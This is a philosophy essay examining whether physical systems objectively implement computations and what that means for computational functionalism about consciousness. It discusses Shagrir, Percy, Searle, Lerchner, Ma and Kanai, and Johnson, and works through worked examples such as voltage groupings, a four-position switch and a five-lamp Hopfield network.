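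Hemmo and Shenker's own solution is that one macrovariable of the brain is identical with the person's experience, and the brain's other macrovariables aren't experiences. They accept that this rules out multiple realisability, and with it computational functionalism. A functionalist who borrowed the solution, by saying that one grouping of the brain's states simply is the one that goes with experience, would still need the kind of general rule she was trying to avoid. She wants to allow that silicon could have the same experience, so she has to say which voltages in a chip correspond to the favoured grouping in the brain.

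### Where the computer ends

Both of Shagrir's groupings apply to a device whose inputs and outputs we have already identified. Percy (2024), in *Are algorithms always arbitrary?*, points out that this takes choices too. To say which algorithm a physical system performs, we have to decide three things:

- where the system ends and its environment begins;
- which of its parts count as inputs and outputs;
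- what the states of those inputs and outputs mean.

Percy argues that nothing inside the system settles any of these choices. *From Maps to Metabolism* gives a similar list and argues that even mechanistic accounts of computation leave these choices to an observer.

Percy illustrates the choice of boundary with a laptop and a robot. A blind user types a maths question into the laptop, which displays it on the screen. The robot reads the screen, works out the answer and says it aloud. We would normally say that the laptop's computation begins at the keyboard and ends at the screen, but for this user it ends when the robot speaks. The change from electricity to light between the machines can't divide the process into two computations, because the laptop may itself contain a magnetic disk and fibre-optic parts as well as transistors.

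Percy uses a circuit that adds two one-bit numbers to illustrate the choice of inputs and outputs. The circuit has one output for the sum digit and another for the carry. If we look only at the sum digit, it is an XOR gate. If we look only at the carry, it is an AND gate, and if we look at both, it is an adder. If we hold one input at 1, the sum digit reverses the other input and the carry copies it. A grandfather clock allows a similar choice. Its hour hand divides half a day into twelve equal parts, but the moments when its two hands overlap divide it into eleven.

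The adder is less of a problem than Shagrir's device. An adder contains an XOR gate and an AND gate, just as a two-bit counter contains a one-bit oscillator, so a functionalist can say that the adder performs addition, XOR and AND without choosing between them. The functionalist has a difficulty only if a whole system and a large part of it would each be enough for a mind.

Percy's examples of the choice of meaning include renaming and different number bases. The digits 100 stand for a hundred in decimal and for four in binary. Percy also includes Shagrir's three-range device, and says that this kind of arbitrariness is not a problem for theories based on causal structure because the mechanism stays the same whatever its states mean. This seems right for number bases but not for Shagrir's device. As the device that is both XOR and OR shows, regrouping the ranges can change the pattern of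 zeros and ones while the mechanism stays the same, which is a problem if experience depends on that pattern.

### Percy's trilemma

Percy thinks people like computational theories of consciousness because they seem to have three advantages: the algorithm affects what a system does (*causal relevance*), any suitable material can run it (*substrate neutrality*), and we can use the theory to identify which systems are conscious without including nearly everything (*assignment discrimination*). Percy argues that the arbitrary choices make it hard for any current theory to keep all three at full strength. The choice of boundary is the hardest to avoid, because every physical system is causally connected to its surroundings.

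| Rule for the boundary | What the rule weakens |
|---|---|
| There must be a special physical boundary, such as one due to quantum entanglement | Substrate neutrality, since a computer can simulate entanglement without having any |
| Only one kind of physical interaction counts, such as electromagnetism | Substrate neutrality, since ordinary computers combine several kinds |
| Every possible boundary counts | Assignment discrimination, since a person and a river together also contain the person's algorithm |
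| The most conscious candidate excludes those that overlap with it | Causal relevance, since being the most conscious adds nothing to what the mechanism does |

Integrated information theory, which measures consciousness by how much a system's parts work as a whole, uses the rule in the last row. Percy says it also weakens assignment discrimination, because it allows XOR gates and protons to be dimly conscious.

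A rule that requires entanglement need not favour brains, since many materials can be entangled. But it conflicts with computational functionalism, because two systems could run the same algorithm and only the entangled one would have the experience. Percy allows an exception if no ordinary computer could simulate the effects of entanglement accurately enough, because entanglement might then be part of the computation itself.

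The trilemma challenges existing theories. Percy disagrees both with critics who think arbitrariness makes every computational theory impossible or nearly impossible, and with defenders who think a stricter definition of computation solves the problem. Percy thinks general principles can't fully settle the matter. A sufficiently complex algorithm might meet the challenge, but nobody has yet specified one that does.

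### Letting every computation count

A functionalist can accept that a device performs all the computations its groupings allow, but say that only some of them matter for experience. The device implements both the AND gate and the OR gate, but neither has a mind. This is close to Chalmers's position, since he doesn't object to one piece of matter having more than one mind.

If one device can perform several computations at once, whether this leads to minds everywhere depends partly on how rare the right computation is. The number of arrangements a system can form is a poor guide to the number of causal mechanisms in it. Percy gives the example of a billion smooth grains of sand on a flat plane, with no wind. The grains can form an enormous number of arrangements, but each can fall to the surface only once, so one fall can set off little else. It is hard to see how anyone could get a long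 chain of logic gates out of this. Similarly, a pail of water does not necessarily contain every pattern just because it has about 10²⁷ atoms.

That helps with sand, but Percy admits that it leaves ponds and trees undecided. To settle those cases, we would have to specify the computation that suffices for experience and then look for it. Percy complains that current theories mostly name features that are too easy to find. In global workspace theory, for example, consciousness involves broadcasting information to many specialised modules. But in a minimal sense, broadcasting occurs whenever one part of a system feeds two others that do different things. Theorists could require a minimum level of complexity, but Percy wants them to explain why consciousness would begin there. Percy would also accept that minds are nearly everywhere, on the grounds that our intuitions about other minds evolved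 for dealing with people and animals.

The rarity of such systems doesn't settle what to say about a machine that someone has built to run two minds at once. In *Can a Brain Possess Two Minds?* (2012), Shagrir objects that accepting such cases would create problems about what a mind can know, undermine the idea that the mental depends on the physical, and make it doubtful that computational functionalism could provide foundations for the science of the mind.

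The problem about knowledge is that if a machine can have extra minds, any of us might be one. Suppose the machine's loudspeaker responds to signals according to the 5-volt boundary. The mind that goes with this boundary sees a red ball and says "red". The mind that goes with the 2.5-volt boundary sees a blue ball and tries to say "blue", but the loudspeaker still says "red". Shagrir describes such extra minds as deluded and epiphenomenal, meaning that they have no effects of their own.

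A functionalist can reply that we have little reason to think human brains contain such a second grouping. It would have to produce a consistent table for a great many neurons at once, and even in Shagrir's single device, one of the three possible groupings doesn't produce one. This reasonably answers the worry about our own brains. But the functionalist still can't say that only one of the minds in the specially built machine matters, because if a computation suffices for an experience, the experience occurs whether or not a report of it comes out of the loudspeaker.

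### Using the most detailed computation

Shagrir's device also implements a table with three values: low, middle and high. The AND and OR tables both follow from this more detailed one, so we could say that the device's real computation is the three-valued one. Papayannopoulos and colleagues attribute a similar view to the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Joe Dewhurst.

In a related proposal from 2001, Scheutz first chooses a physical theory, such as circuit theory, to group a system's states. He then defines the system's *characteristic automaton*, which captures the system's whole causal structure at that level of detail. The system implements any automaton that is no more complex than the characteristic one. This excludes many contrived mappings, but Shagrir replies that his device still implements both AND and OR, since the three-valued table entails both.

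We could go further and say that only the characteristic automaton can give rise to a mind. Shagrir calls this ad hoc, because a woman would then no longer count as having a mind if some of her neurons turned out to have three stable states instead of two. The objection is strong because the extra state might never have made any difference to her. *In defense of the semantic view of computation* (Shagrir 2020) adds that always choosing the more basic structure may undermine the notion of computational equivalence. Engineers would say that an ordinary AND gate and Shagrir's device can do the same job in a circuit, but if only the most detailed table counts, the two never perform the same computation.

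Mallah's first rule of independence permits both two-valued readings if we apply it to whole ranges of voltage, as he allows. Taken strictly, the rule might seem to justify choosing the three-valued table, because it forbids a reading in which the voltage gives more information about the inputs than the label does. With the boundary at 5 volts, we can infer from an output of 0 that at least one input was 0, but from a *low* output we can infer that both were.

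It is also unclear how detailed the table should be. Inputs of 1 volt and 2 volts may have slightly different effects, so a table that distinguished them would be more detailed. If we always prefer the more detailed table, we end up with the device's complete physics, and what the device is made of matters again. Choosing a physical theory beforehand would prevent this. Shagrir points out that computer scientists can choose a theory for practical reasons, such as what is easy to build, but a functionalist has to justify the choice without appealing to anyone's purposes or to the fact that brains have minds.

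### What the device is connected to

Perhaps the device's surroundings determine which computation it performs. Suppose its output controls a robot's arm, which moves if the output is above 2.5 volts and stays still otherwise. It then seems natural to put the boundary at 2.5 volts and call the device an OR gate. In *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan discusses a similar case where an arm moves if either or both of two sensors are stimulated.

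Shagrir replies that we can connect the device to a different arm, which stays still for a low voltage, moves a little for a middle one and moves a lot for a high one. We then have to decide whether a small movement counts as movement, which again means choosing between AND and OR. If we instead define the outputs physically, as particular motions of particular limbs, a robot with metal arms might never perform the same computation as a person, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the material doesn't matter. Defining them this way would also strengthen Putnam's charge of behaviourism, because we would be distinguishing minds mainly by their inputs and outputs.

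Hemmo and Shenker have a more general objection. A computer interacts with its environment in several ways at once. An electromagnetic interaction may link one macrovariable of the computer to one macrovariable of the environment, while gravity links a different pair. We can't say which link fixes the computation without favouring one of the environment's macrovariables over the others, and appealing to a further environment to justify that choice only repeats the problem. They apply this objection to the suggestion that the junctions between nerves and muscles determine what a brain computes. The signals there affect behaviour as we ordinarily describe it, but that description already favours one way of grouping the body's states.

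This doesn't show that every connection is equally good. The first robot's arm responds to a change from 2 volts to 3 but not from 4 to 6, and that is a physical fact about the arm. An account based on connections can therefore settle many ordinary cases, though not the arm with three kinds of movement.

The larger problem for a functionalist is that if the arm determines which computation matters, replacing it with another could change what the machine feels, even if the machine's own voltages stay the same. Shagrir says that anyone who accepts this has given up the claim that the right automaton is sufficient for a mind, because the automaton's connections are needed too. We could treat the arm as part of the automaton, but then we would have to group the arm's states as well.

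Appealing to biological function raises a similar difficulty. On this proposal, the boundary belongs at 2.5 volts if the part's function is to respond to that difference, as a heart's function is to pump blood. Piccinini and other defenders of mechanistic accounts use such functions to say what a system computes. If functions come from evolution or a designer, an exact copy of a brain, formed by chance, would have none. The copy would then lack any experience that depended on them, even though its neurons behaved the same way. If a part's function is instead what it contributes to the organism now, this problem disappears, but experience still depends on more than the computation.

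In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir proposes to solve this by appealing to content, or what a system's states represent. He says that implementation is objective and doesn't depend on content. His device implements both AND and OR, but the content of its states determines which one it *computes*. A laptop's designers and users can supply this content. For a brain, he thinks the content may be objective, but he warns that a computational theory of the mind would then have to explain it without using mental terms. A functionalist who adopts his solution therefore needs an account of representation before she can say which computation a brain performs.

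## Whether a computation exists only for an interpreter

Putnam argued that a rock performs too many computations. Other critics say that nothing, not even a laptop or a brain, performs a computation until somebody interprets it as doing so. If they are right, a better rule for when a system implements a computation won't save computational functionalism. Requiring the system to have separate parts, or the mapping from its physical states to computational states to be short, would only limit which interpretations people may adopt. The theory would still make a toothache depend on an interpreter, when a person can have a toothache without anyone interpreting their brain.

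### Symbols and physics

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, gave the best-known argument for this claim, and he repeated it two years later in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. It has four steps:

1. A computation is, by definition, a manipulation of symbols such as 0 and 1.
2. Physics doesn't define "symbol" or "same symbol". A 1 can be a voltage, the position of a cog or the peck of a trained pigeon.
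3. So a physical state is a symbol only because somebody treats it as one. Searle's term for this is *observer-relative*.
4. So nobody could discover that a brain is a digital computer, though anybody could decide to describe it as one.

This argument doesn't depend on Searle's claim that his wall runs WordStar. He thought a stricter definition of computation, with causal conditions, could probably exclude the wall, but that even a real computer's voltages would still be 0s and 1s only because someone had assigned them those values. In *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*, Endicott (1996) also distinguishes this argument from Searle's earlier one about the Chinese room. There, Searle assumed that a computer has symbols and denied that they give it any meaning, whereas here he denies that it has symbols apart from an observer.

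Searle compares computers with carburettors. Both can be made of many materials, but a carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect, which limits the materials that will work. He thinks a computer only needs states to which someone can assign 0s and 1s.

He accepts, however, that we might discover a pattern of events in someone's brain with the same structure as a run of the text editor vi. He denies only that this would make the brain a computer. Similarly, a rock shaped like a chair wouldn't function as a chair until somebody used it as one.

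A functionalist can accept that the pattern exists and also accept Searle's use of the word "computation". She thinks that experience depends on how a system's states affect one another, including how they would have done so with other inputs. If that organisation exists independently of any interpreter, her view doesn't depend on whether we call it a computation. Searle replies that a pattern has no causal powers beyond those of the neurons or transistors that realise it. But the spacing of cars can explain a traffic jam without exerting a force on them, and a functionalist can likewise explain experience by a pattern without claiming that the pattern has extra powers.

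Searle also asks who reads the brain's symbols. In David Marr's theory of vision, the brain turns a flat image on the retina into a three-dimensional description, and Searle objects that a description needs a reader. Daniel Dennett's standard answer is to replace the clever reader with simpler ones. A machine might multiply six by eight by adding eight sixes together, do the additions by a simple rule for binary digits, and follow that rule with parts that only switch between 0 and 1, so that no part needs any intelligence. Searle replies that somebody still has to treat the states of the simplest parts as 0 and 1.

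The names "0" and "1" depend on an interpreter, but no part of the machine uses those names. A transistor switches when the voltage at its input is high enough, whatever anyone calls that voltage. The brain needs an interpreter only if its states must have meanings before they can have the right effects.

### What an assignment changes

Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, defends part of Searle's argument but thinks "observer-relative" is the wrong term. Looking at a laptop doesn't make it compute, and a chair is still a chair if nobody ever sits on it. Preston also objects to inferring that a property depends on us because it isn't physical. Physics may have no definition of a pump, but a heart would pump blood even if nobody had ever described it as pumping.

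Preston keeps the claim that a device is a computer because its designers once assigned 0 and 1 to its states. He compares this to money. Whether a piece of paper is a banknote is an objective fact, but it depends on what a central bank did in the past. He adds that the designers could just as well have swapped the two digits, and that nothing in physics, chemistry or biology depends on a prior assignment of this kind.

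But the natural sciences also make arbitrary assignments. Physicists call the electron's charge negative and could have called it positive. Electrons would still repel one another. So the fact that we chose the labels doesn't show that what we labelled depends on our choice.

Preston's account may describe well how we use the word "computer", but a functionalist needs a different account of computation for a theory of experience. On Preston's account, if an accident in a scrapyard produced an exact copy of a factory-made laptop, only the original would be a computer, so only the original could feel pain because of its computation.

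In *Universe creation on a computer*, McCabe (2005) reaches a similar conclusion about simulations. He considers the physicist Frank Tipler's suggestion that our universe is a program running on a computer in another universe. He argues that a digital simulation has no objective relation to the system it simulates and exists only as a physical process in the computer's components, so nobody could live in one.

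One reason to accept this is that many different electronic states can realize the same logical state. Suppose a memory cell holds a 1 at any voltage from 3.6 to 5.0, and we distinguish voltages in steps of 0.1. One cell can then hold a 1 in 15 ways, and a thousand cells can do so in 15¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹¹⁷⁶, ways. Two computers can be in the same logical state even if no cell has the same voltage in both, so it may seem that only our convention makes their states the same.

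One description can apply to many physical states without being a convention. Two cups of coffee can be equally hot although their molecules are moving differently. McCabe has a better case about what the bits stand for. The same number in memory could be the mass of a star or the price of a house, and nothing in the computer determines which. That matters to someone who claims that a computer simulating a galaxy contains one. A functionalist claims only that a computer could have the same organisation as a brain, which doesn't require the computer's states to stand for the brain's.

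### Lerchner's mapmaker

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, gives the most detailed recent version of the argument. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind but presents the argument as his own view. We can set it out in five steps:

1. At the scale of brains and chips, physical processes are continuous. Computation requires a finite set of discrete symbols, an alphabet.
2. Physics can make a system settle into stable states, as a transistor settles at 5 volts, but it can't turn those states into symbols. Somebody has to assign them to an alphabet, which Lerchner calls *alphabetization*.
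3. The symbols stand for concepts, and only a being with experiences has concepts. To form the concept of red, someone has to experience many red things and extract what those experiences have in common.
4. So every computation depends on a conscious agent, whom Lerchner calls the *mapmaker*.
5. So computation can't be what produces consciousness. Physics produces consciousness, conscious beings form concepts, and they then use concepts to set up computations.

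He applies this to every kind of computer. A digital chip stores each of a neural network's values in a fixed number of bits, even though the values may look continuous. An analog clock has no bits, but he says it tells the time only because somebody has matched the angles of its hands to the hours. He argues that a robot with sensors and motors still depends on an interpreter, because a converter calibrated by an engineer turns the sensors' voltages into numbers before the program uses them.

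In support of step 2, Lerchner points out that a rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event that may not change the computation. He infers that the computation follows the mapmaker's rules and not the physics. But when such a rise doesn't change a digit, it usually doesn't affect whether the next transistor switches either. An engineer chose the transistor for that reason, but its response doesn't depend on her once it is in place.

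Lerchner's main example is a device that goes through a fixed sequence of voltages. The sequence is a melody under one decoding key, and the same melody backwards, a stream of stock prices or noise under others. He concludes that nothing in the voltages makes one reading correct.

We can test this with Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, which opens with three Gs and an E flat.

| Step | Voltage | Melody | Stock price | Melody backwards |
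|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 V | G | 90 | E flat |
| 2 | 3 V | G | 90 | G |
| 3 | 3 V | G | 90 | G |
| 4 | 1 V | E flat | 85 | G |

Reading the voltages as stock prices only renames the notes. Both readings have three equal items followed by a different one, so a functionalist who thinks experience depends on such patterns can say they describe the same pattern. The backward melody has a different pattern, but no fixed key produces it, because 3 volts would have to mean E flat at the first step and G at the second. A key that changes from step to step could produce it, but we would then be choosing labels to fit the run, as Putnam did with the rock.

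The reading as noise supports Lerchner's case better, because he gets it by grouping the voltages more coarsely or finely. Regrouping can change the pattern, as it does in the device that is an AND gate with one voltage boundary and an OR gate with another. However, we can learn little about which grouping is right from a recording of a few voltages. We also need to know how the device would respond if we changed one of those voltages.

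Step 3 is harder for a functionalist to accept. Lerchner considers the objection that a clustering algorithm can form categories without experience, by grouping similar images. He answers that the centre of such a group is only an address in a mathematical space, and becomes the concept of redness only for someone who has seen red. A functionalist who thinks that seeing red consists in performing a certain computation has no reason to grant this. Also, an adding circuit can respond to its digits whether or not they stand for any concept.

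Lerchner also argues that the meaning of a computer's states has no effects, since a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because anything hurts. But the same reasoning applies to brains, where a channel in a neuron's membrane also opens because of a voltage. Lerchner avoids concluding that experiences have no effects by holding that an experience is itself a physical process, so it has whatever effects that process has. A functionalist can likewise say that a computation is a physical process described by its organisation.

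Lerchner's comparison with photosynthesis raises a different issue. A chip that simulates photosynthesis makes no glucose, so perhaps a chip that simulates a brain has no experience. Ma and Kanai reply that making glucose requires certain chemical reactions, but that we don't know whether experience does. The comparison therefore illustrates Lerchner's view but isn't evidence for it.

### The regress

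Suppose Ann is conscious because of a computation that her brain performs. If every computation needs a conscious interpreter, somebody must interpret Ann's brain. Suppose it is Bob, and he is conscious for the same sort of reason. Then somebody must interpret Bob's brain too. There are only three ways this can go:

- the series of interpreters never ends;
- it leads back to Ann, who must then be conscious already in order to become conscious;
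- it ends with someone whose consciousness doesn't come from a computation.

Lerchner chooses the last option. He adds that the mapmaker is the whole living organism, not a small reader inside the brain. In his view, the organism's metabolism filters its surroundings into separate states.

The argument works against the view that all experience comes from computation, but it doesn't refute computational functionalism as the claim that performing the right computation is sufficient for experience. Suppose people are conscious for biological reasons, and an engineer builds a chip and assigns 0s and 1s to its voltages. By Lerchner's own standard, the chip performs a computation. If that computation is sufficient for a toothache, the chip has a toothache. This isn't circular, because the engineer was conscious before she built the chip.

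So the regress alone doesn't show that a computer can't be conscious. Lerchner also needs the claim that an engineer's choice of labels couldn't make a chip feel pain. Most people, including functionalists, would agree, but that claim is an objection to making experience depend on labels, and it would be just as strong without the regress.

A functionalist can also use the regress to argue against the claim that computations need conscious interpreters. If experience comes from computation and somebody is conscious, then at least one computation took place without an interpreter who was already conscious, so the claim is false. The regress shows only that we can't hold both views, and we need other evidence to decide which to give up.

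Neither view has decisive evidence. The functionalist argument that imagines replacing neurons with chips assumes that people would notice if their experience faded, which Mallah's partial-brain argument gives us reason to doubt. The case for conscious interpreters rests on examples of relabelling and on a disputed theory of concepts. Even if symbols did need something to use them, it wouldn't follow that the user must be conscious, since another part of the machine might be able to use them.

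If someone insists that "computation" means symbols with an interpreter, the functionalist can also restate her view in terms of causal organisation. The regress is then a problem only if causal organisation needs an interpreter too. Ma and Kanai accept that readers who use "computation" this narrowly may regard the position in their paper as related to computational functionalism but distinct from it.

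### Mechanisms instead of symbols

Piccinini's mechanistic account is the best-known attempt to define computation without an interpreter. It defines a computing system as a mechanism that has the function of manipulating certain physical states, called *vehicles*, according to a rule. The rule is *medium-independent*, meaning it concerns differences between the vehicles, not what they are made of. We identify each part of the mechanism by what it contributes to the whole, as we identify a heart's valves by how they direct blood.

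On this account, 4.1 and 4.7 volts are the same digit if the next transistor responds to them the same way. Lerchner objects that even if the mechanism has stable states, somebody still has to decide how to sort them into a finite alphabet. This doesn't seem right for an ordinary chip. Drawing the line between 0 and 1 at 4.4 volts would make a distinction that has no effect on what the chip does next, so it would be a bad description of the chip, however useful somebody found it.

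The account still relies on functions. If a part gets its function from a designer or from evolution, an accidental copy of the part lacks that function. Preston's account has the same difficulty.

In *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024), Neal Anderson and Piccinini rely more on information than on function. Their *robust mapping account* keeps the idea that implementation involves a mapping but adds physical conditions. The main condition is that, as the computation unfolds, the physical states must carry exactly as much information about it as the computational states they stand for.

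Putnam's rock is an example of what this excludes. The rock is in s3 only during the third minute, so we can infer from s3 that the two-state automaton has taken exactly two steps. We can infer only that it has taken an even number of steps from the automaton's own state, A. The rock's physical state therefore carries more information about the run than A does. By contrast, we can infer little about how often anyone has pressed a light switch from the fact that its contacts are touching, if we ignore faint traces such as wear on the metal.

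This resembles Mallah's first rule of independence, which forbids physical states from revealing earlier values that the computational state doesn't reveal. Whether a mapping meets such a condition doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But we have to propose a mapping before we can test it, and more than one can pass. For instance, swapping the names "on" and "off" doesn't change how much information the light switch carries.

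### Labels, partitions and grain

Ma and Kanai's reply to Lerchner builds on their distinction between labels and choices that experiments can show to be wrong. They object that he treats every choice in a description as a choice of label, and they divide these choices into three tiers:

| Choice | Example | Can it be wrong about the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | calling 5 volts "1" or "0" | no, because it only changes names |
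| Partition | where the system ends, which variables to measure, which interventions to allow | yes, if interventions don't have the effects it predicts |
| Grain | how finely to divide the states | yes, because the system's own responses determine the grain once the partition and a criterion are fixed |

A neuroscientist might describe a brain area by its neurons' firing rates or by the voltages across their membranes. She can stimulate some of the neurons and see which description better predicts what the others do. Nobody can run a similar experiment to find out whether 5 volts in a digital circuit really represents a 1 rather than a 0.

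Lerchner could answer that choosing which interventions to allow is just another way of choosing an alphabet. Ma and Kanai reply that two labellings give the same predictions about what happens when we disturb the system, but two partitions can give different ones.

They give several ways for a system to determine its own grain. One uses *effective information*, a measure from the neuroscientist Erik Hoel. To calculate it, we put the system into each of its possible states equally often and find how many bits of information its next state provides about the state we put it in.

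Suppose a switch has four positions. Its contacts touch in three of them, and while they touch, the switch jumps at every tick to one of those three positions at random, possibly the one it is already in. In the fourth position the contacts are apart, and the switch stays there.

| How we divide the positions | Effective information |
|---|---|
| All four separately | 0.81 bits |
| Touching, gap | 1 bit |
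| One touching position together with the gap, the other two touching positions | 0.08 bits |

The natural grouping scores highest because it leaves out the random jumps and keeps the difference that lasts. The score doesn't depend on what we call the groups or on which grouping an observer prefers.

However, we started with a list of four positions and chose this measure over others. Integrated information theory, for example, uses a different measure, which may select a different grain. Our measure also does not always rank one reading above another, since it gives Shagrir's three-range device 0.81 bits whether we read it as an AND gate or an OR gate.

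### Two tests for a computation

Ma and Kanai propose two conditions that any computational property must meet for experience to depend on it. The first, *system-intrinsic instantiation* (C1), requires that the property stay the same if we rename the system's variables without changing how they behave. They compare this to a triangle on a graph, whose angles stay the same if we swap the names of the axes.

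The second condition, C2, is *causal-dynamical organisation under intervention*. The system's variables must constrain one another, and this must show in how the system responds when we change one of them. A strip made of two metals responds reliably to an intervention, since it bends when we heat it. But it fails C2 because, in a simple description, it has only one variable, with no other variable to constrain.

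The two conditions are not sufficient for consciousness, even together. Ma and Kanai leave it to theories of consciousness to add further requirements, such as that information be available throughout the system or that the system have a model of itself.

They apply the conditions to a *Hopfield network*, a network of connected units that settles into stored patterns. We can build a small one from five lamps. It stores the pattern on, on, off, off, on, and the reverse pattern, off, off, on, on, off. The lamps update one at a time. Each lamp takes its value from whichever pattern more of the other four lamps match, and stays as it is if there is a tie.

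Of the 32 possible arrangements of the lamps, sixteen lead to the first pattern and sixteen to the second. These numbers stay the same if we renumber the lamps or swap the words "on" and "off", so they pass C1. If we change one or two lamps after the network has settled, the others restore them, but if we change three, the network settles into the other pattern. The lamps therefore constrain one another in a way that we can detect by intervening, as C2 requires.

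Suppose we replace the network with a lookup table of 32 rows, each giving the final pattern for one starting arrangement. The table gives the same results but goes directly from start to finish, so we can't change one lamp partway through and watch the others correct it. Ma and Kanai conclude that such a table fails both parts of C2.

This depends on how the table is used, not on its being a table. If each lamp had its own table listing its next value for every arrangement of the other four, and consulted that table whenever its turn came, the lamps would correct one another exactly as before. C2 also relies on what a system would do under interventions that never happen, so Maudlin's question about idle machinery applies to it too.

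One of Ma and Kanai's examples is the *transformer*, the kind of neural network behind most current chatbots. A standard transformer produces text one piece at a time, with one pass through the network for each piece. Most of the network's internal activity is temporary, while the text of the conversation, any external memory and the network's fixed weights last. Ma and Kanai therefore say that, however complex each pass is, a transformer that starts afresh with every session doesn't meet C2's requirement that internal organisation last from one session to the next.

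This verdict doesn't cover what happens within a long conversation, and it depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If the stored text is outside the system, little in the system carries over from one pass to the next except the fixed weights. If the text is inside, each pass changes the text and the text changes the next pass, so the system has a part that persists and affects what follows. Altering the text would have the same effect on the next pass in both descriptions, so an experiment can show that the text matters but not whether it belongs to the system.

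Ma and Kanai acknowledge this limit, and don't claim that a physical system chooses its own partition.

### Finding a structure and creating one

Bishop and Nasuto argue in *From Maps to Metabolism* that this remaining choice is enough to show that mechanistic accounts fail. They accept that a good computational model has to match the causes in the mechanism it describes. The philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver made this a rule for explanations in neuroscience, and Bishop and Nasuto consider it a real advance. But they think the rule only separates good descriptions from bad ones, and that describing a brain well in computational terms doesn't make it a computer.

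In their main argument, Bishop and Nasuto claim that a computation is an abstract type. If a brain and a chip perform the same computation, the computation can't be identical to either of them, so it has to be something they have in common. Stricter conditions reduce the number of systems that belong to the type but don't make it less abstract. Bishop and Nasuto infer that an observer is still needed to identify which systems belong.

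The last step confuses identifying the members of a type with making them members. Gold is a type too, and two gold rings share no atoms. Chemists had to choose a way of classifying metals before they could say what the rings had in common, but the atoms in both rings had 79 protons before there were any chemists.

Bishop and Nasuto also describe an experiment in which Nasuto and colleagues used living rat neurons, grown on a grid of electrodes, to control a small robot. The neurons received signals from the robot's sensors and sent signals to its motors. The robot showed no sign of agency or understanding, which Bishop and Nasuto attribute to the lack of a living body with its own metabolism. But a functionalist would expect the same result, because a small culture of neurons isn't organised like a brain. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the robot lacked a necessary living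 body or the right computation.

Their point about energy is more useful. A neuron's ability to fire depends on its supply of the molecule ATP, and some of the ATP that cells release breaks down into adenosine, which slows later firing. A neuron's behaviour therefore depends partly on its metabolic history. This is a good reason to include more variables than firing rates in a model of the brain, but not a reason to think that no computation could include them.

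The objection now applies only to the choice of boundary and variables, which is like a cartographer's choice of which river mouths to include on a map of catchments. Once she has chosen, the slope of the land determines which hills drain to which mouth, and she can get this wrong. If she chooses a mouth further upstream, she gets a smaller catchment. Both catchments exist whichever she chooses, but the land doesn't determine which one she should draw.

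Likewise, we can describe a chatbot with or without its stored text, or a brain with or without its spinal cord, and each description picks out causal relations that would exist even if nobody had described them. Searle and Lerchner are therefore right that labels depend on us but wrong to conclude that no computational structure exists without an interpreter. If a toothache occurs in one of these structures, it doesn't need an observer to exist.

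Ma and Kanai's answer is less complete when several structures pass every test. Experiments can show that all of these structures are real, but the functionalist also has to say which of them come with experiences, and their being real doesn't settle that. If she chose a boundary around a brain to suit her purpose, as a cartographer can choose a catchment, then whether someone has a toothache would depend on that purpose.

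Her critics have the same problem. Lerchner says that experience depends on a system's physical constitution, and that something non-biological could have the right one. Since no two brains are alike in every detail, he has to say which physical differences matter. Bishop and Nasuto have to say what counts as a metabolism and where an organism ends, for example whether its gut bacteria are part of it. If every such choice made the result depend on an observer, metabolism would be no better a basis for experience than computation.

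## Listing, counting and matching experiences without a chosen frame

Suppose you shake a bag of popcorn. On one contrived interpretation, the moving kernels have simulated somebody's torture, and on other interpretations they haven't. Johnson (2017), in *Against Functionalism*, asks whether you have tortured anyone, and says a computationalist can only answer that you both did and didn't. He was criticising the Foundational Research Institute, a Berlin group that studied how to reduce suffering, and especially Tomasik's writings on consciousness. Johnson thinks the same problem arises for every brain and computer, because there is no principled way to work out from a system's physics which computations it performs.

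A functionalist can answer the popcorn example, because the kernels don't respond to one another as the parts of a brain do, and no mapping from their movements to a mind's computations is both short and quick to apply. Johnson also claims more generally that working out which computations matter most is "provably impossible", since a physical system always has several computational interpretations. But having several interpretations doesn't rule out one being best, just as one of the many routes from London to Edinburgh is the shortest. Johnson would have to show that no rule can choose between the interpretations.

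He nearly allows for such a rule when he agrees with Tomasik that some interpretations are more natural than others and urges the institute to make the idea systematic. He also suggests that functionalists might turn to *hypercomputation*, computation by machines more powerful than any Turing machine. This seems unlikely to help, because it adds computations to choose from without removing any.

Johnson's demand combines three tasks:

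- list the computations that a system performs;
- count how many times it is performing each one;
- match each computation to an experience.

### Listing the computations of a small machine

In later work, Johnson imagines a cube of space one millimetre across and says that we can't list the computations inside it, because any mapping we use will be arbitrary. We can do better for a very small machine, such as a version of the four-position switch that cycles through its three touching positions in a fixed order (1, 2, 3, then back to 1) instead of jumping at random. In position 4, where the contacts are apart, the switch still stays there.

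We can divide four positions into groups in 15 ways. A grouping gives us a computation only if the present group determines the next one. If we put 1 and 2 together, for example, the grouping fails, because 1 leads to a position inside the group and 2 leads out of it. Only three of the 15 groupings work:

- each position separately, which gives an automaton with four states;
- positions 1, 2 and 3 together and position 4 alone, which gives two states that never change;
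- all four positions together, which gives the trivial automaton with one state.

Ignoring differences in state names, that list is complete for this switch when it is treated as a unit and considered one tick at a time. Johnson also wants a way to establish that a computation is *not* occurring, and the same test provides one. For example, it rules out every automaton with three states, because no grouping of these positions gives one.

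Listing a system's computations takes much more work as the system gets larger. We can divide the 32 arrangements of the five-lamp network into groups in about 1.3 × 10²⁶ ways. But a functionalist only needs to be able to find out whether a system performs a given computation, and she can do that without the full list, just as a doctor can find out whether a patient has malaria without listing all the patient's illnesses.

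However, the test doesn't require us to start from those four positions. We could have described the switch by the location of every atom, or included the finger that presses it. Johnson's objection is much stronger against the starting description than against the list we derive from it.

### Four meanings of "frame-invariant"

Critics of functionalism often ask for a description of experience that is *frame-invariant*, meaning the same under every admissible choice of description. They may have any of four choices in mind:

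| What we change | Example |
|---|---|
| The names of the states | calling 5 volts "0" instead of "1" |
| The grain | dividing a voltage into two ranges instead of three |
| The observer's motion | describing a computer from a passing spaceship |
| The description language | giving a long mapping a one-word name |

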